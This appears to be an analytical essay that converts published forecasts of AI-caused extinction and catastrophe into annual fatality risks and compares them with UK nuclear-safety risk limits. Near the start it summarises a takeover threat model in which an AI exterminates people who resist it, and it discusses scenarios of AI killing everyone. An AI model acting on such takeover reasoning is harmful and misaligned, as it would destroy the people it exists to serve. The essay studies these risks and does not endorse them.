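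Levin argues in a reply on the forum LessWrong that AI would probably kill either very few people or nearly all of them, because people who saw billions of deaths coming would fight back, and the AI would either lose early or exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

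Levin puts the expected share of people killed in a takeover at around 89%. This is based on guesses of a 29% chance of extinction or something close to it, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. The 89% apparently comes from excluding the last group as cases without a takeover and assuming that half of people die in the middle group, since (29% + 4%) / 37% is 89%. Averaged over all cases, the share is about a third. Either figure gives the right individual risk when multiplied by the matching probability, but multiplying the 89% by the chance of *any* bad outcome from AI would give far too many deaths.

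Kestin and Soares report that the median answer to the 2023 survey's question about extinction or disempowerment was 5%. Multiplying this by the share of people killed gives a 2.5% risk of death with Redwood Research's figure of one half, and 4.5% with Levin's 89%. The question set no date, but if the researchers were thinking of the period to 2100, the average share killed would have to be below about 15% for the annual risk to fall under HSE's upper limit.

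### Dying of something else first

Even the forecast probability of human extinction from AI differs from the chance that a person alive today will die from AI, because most people alive today will die of something else before 2100. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) puts the average remaining life expectancy of the world's population at about 40 years and deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. Those deaths amount to roughly one person in 130 each year.

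An annualised risk avoids this problem because it applies to whoever is alive in a given year, which in 2090 will include many people not yet born. A person's *lifetime* risk from the same hazard depends on how many years they are exposed to it. If the annual risk is small and constant, the lifetime risk is roughly the annual risk multiplied by the person's remaining life expectancy.

The table shows how a 10% chance of extinction by the end of 2100, spread evenly from the end of 2026, would affect three people who would otherwise die after exactly 20, 40 and 70 more years. The last column gives how much life each person loses on average, counting the likely case in which nothing happens as zero.

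| Years left | Annual risk | Chance of dying in the catastrophe | Average loss of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 700 | 2.8% | 3.4 months |
| 40 | 1 in 700 | 5.5% | 1.1 years |
| 70 | 1 in 700 | 9.5% | 3.4 years |

All three exceed HSE's upper limit by the same factor. But the person with 70 years left is more than three times as likely to die in the catastrophe as the person with 20, and loses twelve times as much life on average.

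The added risk is also proportionally larger for young people, because their other risks of death are lower. Bostrom gives the yearly death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries as 0.05–0.08%. An extra risk of one in 700, or 0.14%, would be two to three times all their other risks of death combined. For a man of 60 in HSE's 1992 figures, it would raise the yearly risk of death by less than a tenth.

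### Weighting deaths by years of life lost

HSE's limits count every death equally, whatever the victim's age, but an appendix to its 1992 document described a way to adjust for years of life lost. HSE was thinking of radiation, which mostly kills through cancers that appear decades after exposure. A person who dies this way typically loses about 15 years of life, compared with about 35 for an accidental death. HSE thought that ignoring this difference exaggerated the importance of radiation deaths, and suggested multiplying their probability by 15/35, or about 0.43.

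HSE also considered discounting, which economists use to give less weight to later harms. A radiation death comes 20 years later than an accidental one, so at a discount rate of 3% a year its weight is 0.55. For a rate of 5%, HSE printed a weight of about 0.45, but the correct figure is 0.38. HSE preferred the simple ratio of years, which it thought was probably less open to argument.

A sudden extinction would kill people of all ages, so the average victim would lose Bostrom's 40 years. The weight is 40/35, or 1.14, relative to an accidental death, which barely changes the comparison with the limits, and 40/15, or 2.7, relative to a radiation death. Nuclear inspectors apply the limits to radiation deaths, so if we judge risks by years of life lost, an AI risk of one in ten thousand is considerably worse than a radiation risk of the same size.

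Bostrom argues in the other direction by counting the years of life that AI might add. If superintelligence either killed everyone at once or raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would increase the average person's expected lifespan as long as the chance of annihilation was below 97%. If it raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the threshold would be one in three. Both thresholds are thousands of times HSE's upper limit, mainly because Bostrom subtracts the expected loss from the expected gain, whereas HSE limits the chance of being killed almost regardless of what the survivors gain.

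## Published estimates converted and compared with the limits

Every conversion below uses the constant-risk formula. Each horizon runs from the date of the forecast to the end of the last year it covers, so a forecast through 2100 covers 78 years if made in 2022 and 74.5 years if made in mid-2026.

Four combinations of probability and horizon serve as reference points:

- **10% over 10 years.** The tenth root of 0.9 is 0.98952, so the annual risk is 0.01048, or one in 95. This is 105 times HSE's upper limit.
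- **10% over 100 years.** As in the opening example, the annual risk is one in 950. This is 10.5 times the upper limit.
- **5% over 100 years.** The hundredth root of 0.95 is 0.999487, so the annual risk is 0.000513, or one in 1,950. This is 5.1 times the upper limit.
- **0.01% over 100 years.** The hundredth root of 0.9999 is 0.999999, so the annual risk is one in a million, which is HSE's lower limit.

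### Panels and surveys from 2025 and 2026

The newest group forecast of mass death from AI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Of the experts, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry.

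In the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, which leaves AI as a capable assistant to human workers, and once assuming rapid progress, which produces AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers as 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 with rapid progress, and 0.08%, 1% and 2% by the same years with slow progress.

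If "by" a given year means by the end of that year, the rapid-progress answers convert to annual catastrophe risks of one in 450, one in 480 and one in 710. An average person's annual risk of death is between 10% and 100% of the catastrophe risk, depending on the death toll. Even at 10%, the lowest of these risks, from the forecast to 2100, is one in 7,100 per year, which exceeds the upper limit.

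The slow-progress answers convert to annual catastrophe probabilities of one in 5,600, one in 2,400 and one in 3,700. At these probabilities, the region an average person's risk falls in depends on the death toll. For the forecast to 2100, the one in 3,700 figure, that risk is one in 37,000 per year if the catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, which is inside the tolerable region. It exceeds the upper limit if the average toll is above 37% of humanity.

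The Institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold. That fits the answers for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed over whether any disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

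The same wave shows that a high probability of an event can imply a very small individual risk. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event killed exactly 50 people out of 8 billion, the experts' estimate would imply an added yearly risk of death of about one in four billion for an average person, which is thousands of times below the lower limit.

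*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports estimates of the chance of a larger event, a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. In late 2025, 272 international experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in a three-round Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions each round. Assuming business as usual, they judged that 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing such an outcome. Assuming pragmatic safety measures, they put the number at five.

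"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A 10% chance over five years of an event that kills one million people gives an average person a risk of about one in 400,000 per year, two and a half times the lower limit. The same forecast would imply no risk of death if the damage were purely financial. Adding up the 18 risks would not give a reliable total, because a single disaster could count under several headings, such as cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities.

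Some other recent surveys give no probability that the formula can use. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in November in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but a preference about speed cannot be converted into an annual risk. Kestin and Soares did collect probabilities when they surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. However, these people had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and the question set no time limit and told them to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

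*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the same basic question. Their 10% estimate has no time horizon. It also adds only weak evidence to what people had already said, because the models learned from human writing, presumably including a good deal about p(doom).

### The September 2026 dispute

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes him as saying that both companies are "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, and estimates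 that researchers had discussed among themselves for years reached a mass audience within days.

Hubinger's estimate is unusually easy to convert because it specifies the event and the period. It is the first of the four reference points, and it converts to an annual risk of at least one in 95, which is at least 105 times the upper limit. That risk is nearly five times the highest annual rate implied by the LEAP experts' answers, and the LEAP rate is for a catastrophe that most people might survive.

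Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's post correctly, then restates it as a chance of more than 10% that AI destroys humanity by 2030. This rewording more than doubles the annual risk that Hubinger described, because a 10% chance over the 4.3 years to the end of 2030 is one in 41 per year.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects higher estimates from the same weeks. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70% chance of extinction within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. This converts to a yearly risk of 33%, about 3,300 times the upper limit. Williams's figure depends on a condition that may not hold, so it is not directly comparable with Hubinger's.

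Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, but the statement Klainerman cites includes no time horizon. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of DeepMind, who thinks the chance is at least 10% and calls that "ridiculously high". Axios cites Elon Musk, whose estimate is up to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase does not specify how many people would die, if any.

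None of these four estimates can be converted to an annual risk without a time horizon. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, say that p(doom) typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century. On that reading, Irving's 50% is equivalent to an annual risk of one in 108. If Irving meant the next ten years, the annual risk is one in 15.

Axios observes that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Hubinger's estimate is at least a thousand times HSE's benchmark of one in 100,000 per year for new nuclear power stations. Critics of the September figures mostly disputed that the numbers mean anything. In *The problem with P(doom)*, for instance, Harford (2026) mocks the practice of making up a number and giving it a name.

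### Older surveys and forecasts

The most quoted figures in this debate are now several years old. Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey behind these figures in 2023, with 2,778 AI researchers. They asked about extinction in several wordings, two of which are easy to confuse.

One question asked about extinction or disempowerment with no time limit. The median answer was 5%, and Kestin and Soares report a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 respondents. The other question asked about the same outcome within the next 100 years. Its median was also 5%, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives its mean as 14.4%. Only the answers to the second question can go into the formula, because the first question doesn't specify a period.

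AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four versions of the question, with medians of 5% for three and 10% for the other. It points out that anyone who sees a 5% chance within 100 years should see at least a 5% chance for all time. The matching medians are consistent with that, and may mean that most respondents placed the danger within a century anyway.

The third reference point is the 100-year median, which converts to one in 1,950 per year. The mean converts to one in 640, three times as high, because a minority of researchers gave very large probabilities. The median describes a typical researcher, but the mean is the better figure for someone who picks a researcher at random and adopts that person's forecast. If the outcome kills everyone, the median is 5 times the upper limit and the mean is 16 times. The wording also includes disempowerment, which might not kill everyone, and the median would fall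 into the tolerable region if fewer than a fifth of people died on average.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. They made forecasts, tried to persuade one another, and then forecast again. Their final median probabilities of extinction caused by AI by 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among domain experts. These convert to annual individual fatality risks of one in 20,500 and one in 2,600. The superforecasters' risk is about half HSE's upper limit, and the experts' is nearly four times the limit.

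*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller follow-up that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, after months of argument had failed to close that gap. The Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at the project's funder and members of the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned group. The participants spent eight weeks on the question. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, or one in 350 per year, and the sceptics' was 0.12%, or one in 65,000 per year. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so these medians represent two ends of the debate and don't show how many people hold either view.

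Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has produced figures on both sides of the upper limit. In late 2025, its page for *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) listed a 2% forecast on a related question, whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. That is one in 3,700 per year. At about the same time, the forecast for human extinction by 2100 from any cause (jzima, 2017) was 1%, or one in 7,400 per year. The risk from AI alone can hardly be twice the risk from all causes. The two questions differ slightly in what they count, but they are also answered by different people, whose forecasts need not be consistent.

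*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* found an earlier, larger discrepancy between Metaculus forecasts. One question put extinction before 2100 at 0.3%, while a series of linked questions implied a 12% chance that the population falls by more than 95%. Over roughly 75 years, these probabilities equate to annual risks of one in 25,000 and one in 580.

Relatively few individual forecasts state a time horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), gave a one in ten chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years, which is the second reference point. In December 2024, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, gave a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within 30 years. This converts to between one in 285 and one in 135 per year. Axios repeated Hinton's range in September 2026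 but omitted the 30-year horizon.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two extreme estimates. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun regards it as effectively zero. Lists of p(doom) figures usually give LeCun's as below 0.01%. If that figure covers a century, the annual risk is below the lower limit, as the fourth reference point shows. If it covers ten years, the annual risk could be as high as one in 100,000.

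### The estimates side by side

The table lists estimates from newest to oldest, and those from 2024 or earlier are historical. The annualised risk is the risk of the event itself. The last column compares a person's risk with HSE's limits, assuming the event kills everyone. The exception is the LEAP rows, where the ranges cover death tolls from a tenth of humanity to all of it.

| Source | Date | Event | Horizon | Cumulative probability | Annualised risk | Region |
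|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% | Over 1 in 95 | Above the upper limit, by a factor of over 105 |
| Williams, if no regulation or slowdown | September 2026 | Human extinction | 3 years | 70% | 1 in 3 | Above the upper limit, by a factor of 3,300 |
| LEAP experts (median), if AI progress is rapid | June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | To 2100 | 10% | 1 in 710 | Above the upper limit, by a factor of 1.4 to 14 |
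| LEAP experts (median), if AI progress is slow | June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | To 2100 | 2% | 1 in 3,700 | From the tolerable region to 2.7 times the upper limit |
| Metaculus | Late 2025 | AI reduces the population below 5,000 | Before 2100 | 2% | 1 in 3,700 | Above the upper limit, by a factor of 2.7 |
| Hinton | December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% | 1 in 285 to 1 in 135 | Above the upper limit, by a factor of 35 to 74 |
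| AI researchers (median) | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 1 in 1,950 | Above the upper limit, by a factor of 5.1 |
| AI researchers (mean) | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | 14.4% | 1 in 640 | Above the upper limit, by a factor of 16 |
| AI researchers (median) | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% | None | Cannot be placed |
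| Follow-up to the tournament, concerned group (median) | 2023 | Existential catastrophe | To 2100 | 20% | 1 in 350 | Above the upper limit, by a factor of 29 |
| Follow-up to the tournament, sceptics (median) | 2023 | Existential catastrophe | To 2100 | 0.12% | 1 in 65,000 | Tolerable region, 15 times the lower limit |
| Tournament, domain experts (median) | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | To 2100 | 3% | 1 in 2,600 | Above the upper limit, by a factor of 3.9 |
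| Tournament, superforecasters (median) | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | To 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 20,500 | Tolerable region, 49 times the lower limit |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% | 1 in 950 | Above the upper limit, by a factor of 10.5 |
| LeCun | Undated | Existential catastrophe | None | Below 0.01% | None | Below the lower limit if the horizon is a century |

Most of the estimates that specify a time horizon are above the upper limit. Those from Metaculus, the tournament's experts and the median AI researcher are about three to five times the limit, so a lower assumed death toll or a modest revision to the forecasts could bring them under it. The individual forecasts of Ord, Hinton and Hubinger are ten to a hundred or more times the limit, and would have to be wrong by much more to fall below it.

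The superforecasters' and sceptics' estimates fall in the tolerable region, as does part of the range for slow AI progress. Under HSE's framework, whoever creates a risk of one in 20,500 or one in 65,000 must still keep it as low as reasonably practicable. Both estimates also exceed the benchmark for new nuclear power stations, although people often cite these two groups as evidence that fears about AI are exaggerated.

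No group with a stated horizon has a median close to the lower limit. The tournament superforecasters' median of 0.38% would have to fall to 0.0078% to reach it. LeCun's figure is the only one in the table that could be below that limit, and only if he had a long enough period in mind.

The highest estimates equal or exceed the risk of death from all other causes combined. Hubinger's estimate of one in 95 per year would slightly more than double a person's risk of dying, which averages about one in 100 per year over a lifetime. At that rate, AI would be more than eleven times as likely as all other causes combined to kill a 20-year-old man that year, based on HSE's 1992 figures. Williams's estimate of one in three is about thirty times the lifetime average.

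## How the time horizon changes the result

Suppose an event in 2035 has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and no other year carries any risk. Each person's risk in 2035 is then 100 times HSE's upper limit of one in ten thousand per year. Averaging over a century reduces the annual risk to about that limit, and averaging over ten thousand years reduces it to the lower limit of one in a million. The danger to people alive in 2035 is the same in all three cases, because the longer averages only add years without risk.

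This dilution works on any one-off risk with a probability below 100%. Solving the constant-risk formula for the number of years gives the averaging period needed to reach a given annual risk.

| Probability of the one-off event | Years needed to reach the upper limit | Years needed to reach the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 1,050 | 105,000 |
| 50% | 6,900 | 693,000 |
| 90% | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

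Many forecasters use a time horizon of a century. When averaged over 100 years, any one-year risk of less than 1% falls below the upper limit.

For the same cumulative probability, a shorter horizon means a higher annual risk. A 10% probability is equivalent to one in 950 per year over 100 years, one in 285 over 30 years and one in 95 over ten. People who say "10%" with different horizons in mind are therefore making different forecasts. Someone who gives 10% for the next decade and expects the yearly risk to stay the same should give 27% for 30 years and 65% for a century. Giving 10% for all three periods only makes sense if there is no risk after the first decade.

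A probability with no time horizon cannot be converted into an annual risk. A 10% chance that AI eventually kills everyone could mean a 10% risk next year and none afterwards, or a tiny risk in each of the next million years. Even a constant risk of one in a million per year adds up to near certainty over ten million years, so anyone who puts the eventual probability at 10% must expect the danger to fade or end. The annual risk depends on when that happens, which the forecast doesn't specify.

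### State risks and transition risks

Bostrom's distinction between state risks and transition risks gives a reason to expect the danger to end. McAleese (2022) uses it in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* to examine whether humanity should want superintelligent AI sooner or later. A *state risk* accumulates for as long as a vulnerable condition lasts. Asteroid impact is the standard example, and McAleese cites Ord's estimate that it has about a one in a million chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe. A *transition risk*, which McAleese calls a step risk, is concentrated during or just after a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI.

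The horizon makes little difference to the annual figure for a state risk, because each extra year adds a similar amount of risk. Ord's estimate for all natural hazards is one in 10,000 per century. Averaged over either a decade or a thousand years, that is one in a million per year, the same as the lower limit. For a transition risk, the annual figure keeps falling as the horizon lengthens, because nearly the same total risk is divided by more years.

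McAleese treats superintelligence as a transition risk because its creation should result in either a catastrophe or an aligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals that are good for people. An aligned superintelligence would not be a danger itself, and McAleese expects it to be powerful enough to prevent every other existential catastrophe. The cumulative probability of catastrophe therefore rises steeply when the AI is created and then stays flat.

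Treating AI risk as a single transition assumes that one event is decisive. If companies release a series of increasingly capable systems, each release is a separate transition. If people can misuse an obedient AI, the danger lasts as long as such systems exist, which makes it closer to a state risk.

A survey that Hadshar reports suggests that forecasters disagree about how the risk is spread over time. After the 2022 tournament, participants estimated the probability of human extinction, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. The median domain expert gave 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200, which puts nearly all the risk before 2100, as the transition model predicts. The median superforecaster gave 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, which puts two-thirds of the risk after 2100, at least 30 years after AGI arrived. However, the question did not specify a cause of extinction,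 so some of the later risk may be unrelated to AI.

Delaying a state risk by a year spares everyone a year of exposure, but delaying a transition risk reduces deaths from it only if people use the time to make the transition safer or if some of them die of other causes first. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. By these estimates, the risk would be 40% if superintelligence arrived in 2032 and 20% if it arrived in 2052.

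Annualised from 2022 to the arrival date, the 40% chance of catastrophe over ten years is 5% per year, and the 20% chance over 30 years is 0.74% per year. The chance of catastrophe halves, but the annual figure falls almost sevenfold, mostly because the longer horizon spreads the risk over three times as many years.

### Risk by year of arrival

The transition model gives a simple expression for the risk in any particular year:

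risk in year t = (chance that advanced AI arrives in year t) × (chance of catastrophe if it does)

Suppose advanced AI has a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2100 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone when it arrives. The cumulative probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. Spread over 74 years, that is about 0.13% per year, or one in 785. But in a year when AI has a 10% chance of arriving, the risk is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, which is about eight times the average and 100 times the upper limit of one in 10,000 per year.

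The risk in a given year also depends on when someone estimates it. Suppose forecasters in 2026 see a 50% chance that AI arrives before 2035, a 10% chance that it arrives in 2035, and a 1% risk of catastrophe in 2035. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2034, the chance that it arrives in 2035 becomes 10% out of the remaining 50%, or 20%. The risk of catastrophe that year doubles to 2%, although no one has learned anything about how dangerous AI is. If developers then become certain that they will finish in 2035, the risk rises to 10%. A regulator who judges each year as it comes would use these later estimates, since they describe the danger people face at the time.

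The same expression gives the annual chance of arrival at which the risk reaches each limit. If AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe on arrival, the risk exceeds the upper limit in any year when AI has more than a 0.1% chance of arriving. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the threshold is a 1% chance of arrival. The thresholds for the lower limit are a hundred times lower. So the estimates of people who consider AI fairly safe can still imply a risk above the upper limit if they expect it to arrive soon.

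The model crudely assumes that any catastrophe happens in the year AI arrives. Spreading the risk over the ten years after arrival lowers the peak and makes the risk last longer. The model also assumes that the chance of catastrophe is the same whenever AI arrives, while McAleese expects it to fall as safety research progresses.

In 2022 a 23-year-old man in Britain used this model to compare his risk of dying from AI with his risk of dying from everything else. He took the probability of AGI arriving in each year from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He then multiplied it by 7.9%, the chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives, which he took from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. For other causes of death he used British actuarial tables, which give the probability of dying at each age.

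Over the 30 years to 2052, his estimated risk of dying was 3.7% from AI and 5.3% from all other causes. If he died in that period, there was a 41% chance that AI would be the reason. The 3.7% figure implies a 47% chance that AGI arrives by 2052. The annual risk is about one in 800 from AI and one in 550 from everything else. The AI risk alone is nearly 13 times the upper limit.

The 41% depends heavily on the choice of 30 years, as he acknowledged. Over a whole lifetime, his chance of dying from any cause approaches 100%, while his chance of dying from AI can't exceed 7.9% in his model. AI's share of his total risk of death therefore drops from 41% to less than 8%, even though the assumed danger is the same.

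Readers also pointed out that Carlsmith's definition of catastrophe includes outcomes in which people lose power but survive, so the 3.7% probably overstates the risk of death. One reader noted that if the AI estimate were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the 41% could be anything from 6% to 87%. The author expected the 7.9% to be too low if AGI came early, because there would be less time to make it safe.

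### Rates from forecasts for several dates

Some forecasters give probabilities for more than one date, which makes it possible to see how the risk changes over time without assuming a model of AI's arrival. Let P₁ be the cumulative probability by date t₁, and P₂ the cumulative probability by a later date t₂. To avoid the catastrophe until t₂, humanity has to avoid it until t₁ and then get through the years in between. If the hazard rate is constant during those years,

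1 − P₂ = (1 − P₁) × e^(−h(t₂ − t₁))

and rearranging gives the rate:

h = ln[(1 − P₁)/(1 − P₂)]/(t₂ − t₁)

According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.0001% chance of causing extinction by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The median domain expert gave 0.02%, 1.1% and 3% for the same years. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, superforecasters gave 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13%, and experts gave 0.35%, 5% and 12%. The experts' extinction forecasts imply an annual rate of ln(0.9998/0.989)/20, or 0.00054, between 2030 and 2050. The table applies the formula to all four sets of answers.

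| Event and group | 2022–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 | Average to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 14,300 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Extinction, domain experts | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Catastrophe, domain experts | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 420 | 1 in 650 | 1 in 610 |

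The superforecasters' average annual extinction risk of one in 20,500 describes none of the three periods well. Up to 2030, the rate is an eighth of the lower limit, so HSE would call the risk broadly acceptable. After 2050, it is 70% of the upper limit. Applying the average to a year in the 2020s would overstate the risk they forecast by a factor of about 400.

The experts' extinction rate starts in the tolerable region, peaks between 2030 and 2050 at more than five times the upper limit, and then declines. A transition risk would produce roughly this pattern if AI were most likely to arrive in those two decades. These rates are still averages over 20 or 50 years, so the risk in a single year could be much higher.

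The rates are less precise than they look because they come from the differences between group medians, and only 29 experts answered the extinction question. The answers date from October 2022 or earlier. In mid-2026, LEAP's experts gave forecasts for the same three years. Their catastrophe forecasts for rapid AI progress imply an annual rate of one in 450 up to 2030, one in 485 from 2030 to 2050 and one in 925 after that. For slow progress, the rates are one in 5,600, one in 2,200 and one in 4,900. The rate is highest before 2030 if progress is rapid, and between 2030 and 2050 if it is slow.

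Clancy had already extracted annual rates from the tournament's answers about pandemics. He wanted to test the idea of a "time of perils", a period that begins when advanced biology lets small groups engineer deadly viruses. If forecasters expected one, their forecasts should show the annual risk from engineered pathogens rising, especially compared with other pathogens.

For engineered pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity, the biosecurity experts' answers implied a rate of 0.18% per year up to 2030, 0.35% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.05% from 2050 to 2100. The superforecasters' rates were 0.04%, 0.06% and 0.05%. After 2030, the experts' rate for engineered pandemics nearly doubled, while their rate for other pandemics rose by half. The superforecasters' rate for other pandemics fell slightly. Clancy considered this weak evidence for a time of perils. Most of the changes were smaller than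 the uncertainty in the medians, and there were only 14 biosecurity experts.

For his economic model, Clancy replaced these changing rates with a single annual peril rate, a fixed extra probability of death that applies every year from the start of the time of perils. He judged that a rate between 0.002% and 0.04% (one in 50,000 to one in 2,500) fitted the forecasts best. This treats engineered pandemics as a state risk with a start date, so delaying the time of perils by a year spares each person one year of the extra risk. The same calculation would be wrong for a transition risk from AI, because the delay would only postpone the dangerous year.

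### How regulators and engineers treat uneven risk

HSE had to deal with risk that varies over time when it compared radiation with ordinary industrial accidents. A nuclear worker exposed to low doses over several years has practically no extra risk of death for the first 10 to 20 years. The risk then rises and peaks 10 to 20 years after the exposure ends. In 1992, HSE added up the whole radiation risk and averaged it over the years of exposure.

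HSE averages the cancer risk over the years of work. Averaging over all the years in which the cancer might appear would make the annual risk look lower. For AI, the equivalent of HSE's method would be to average over the years in which people create the danger. If a decade of development produced a 10% chance of a catastrophe at some unknown time in the following century, this method would give an annual risk of one in 95, while averaging over the century would give one in 950.

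ONR accepts in its 2014 principles that annual averages can be the wrong measure when the danger is brief, for example during a repair that requires operators to disconnect a safety system. It expects operators to keep such periods as short as reasonably practicable, to be able to reverse the operation if something goes wrong, and to take any practicable precaution even if the danger will soon pass. It also tells them to avoid short-term risks that would exceed the basic safety level if they continued all year, except in special circumstances that the operator justifies in advance.

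Suppose a one-week operation has a one in 100,000 chance of killing a nearby resident. That adds a tenth of the upper limit to the resident's risk for the year. If the same level of danger continued for 52 weeks, the risk would be one in 1,900, more than five times the limit. The operation would therefore fail ONR's test even though its risk averaged over the year is within the limit.

The 2026 draft is more permissive. With a proper justification, ONR would accept some periods of heightened risk that would exceed the annual levels. But ONR adds a warning against changing how often an activity takes place merely to lower its annualised risk, and tells inspectors to be wary of operators who keep extending a supposedly temporary period. The second warning would matter for AI if developers promised with each new generation of systems that the dangerous phase was nearly over.

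The Office for Nuclear Regulation's October 2025 guidance sometimes allows an operator not to upgrade an ageing plant if its closure date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years. The risk must still stay below the basic safety level until the plant closes. AI development has no fixed end date, so this allowance would be hard to claim.

A more promising argument for AI developers comes from decommissioning, where ONR may accept a temporary increase in risk because the site will be safer afterwards. McAleese's aligned superintelligence, which protects humanity from every other existential risk, would be an extreme case. ONR expects operators to compare the temporary risk with the risk of doing nothing, and to consider alternatives.

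On McAleese's figures, waiting another year reduces the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point and adds about 0.0001% of natural risk. If those were the only dangers, the reduction would be about 10,000 times the added risk. McAleese points out that other technologies, such as synthetic biology, could make waiting far more dangerous. If their combined risk exceeds about 1% per year, going faster would be safer.

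Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, argue that a single annual probability does not describe the risk to a dike or dam if climate change raises the chance of flooding during its lifetime. They propose that engineers instead state the years in which the structure will be in use and the probability of failure over that whole period.

One example is a dike on a coast where both the typical height of the year's worst flood and its variability grow by 0.2% a year. To keep the chance of at least one flood between 2015 and 2064 at 5%, the dike must withstand a water level of 11.5 metres. If designers assumed the climate would stay as it was in 2015, they would build for only 10.9 metres. A dike in service from 2065 to 2114 would need to withstand 12.6 metres to give the same protection.

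The example also shows why the average waiting time until a flood is an unreliable guide to how safe a dike is while in use. For the 11.5-metre dike, the average wait is 251 years if the climate keeps changing and 788 years if the change stops in 2064, but the dike is equally safe while in use in both cases. Similarly, averaging AI risk over a century requires assumptions about decades that may have little bearing on the danger during development.

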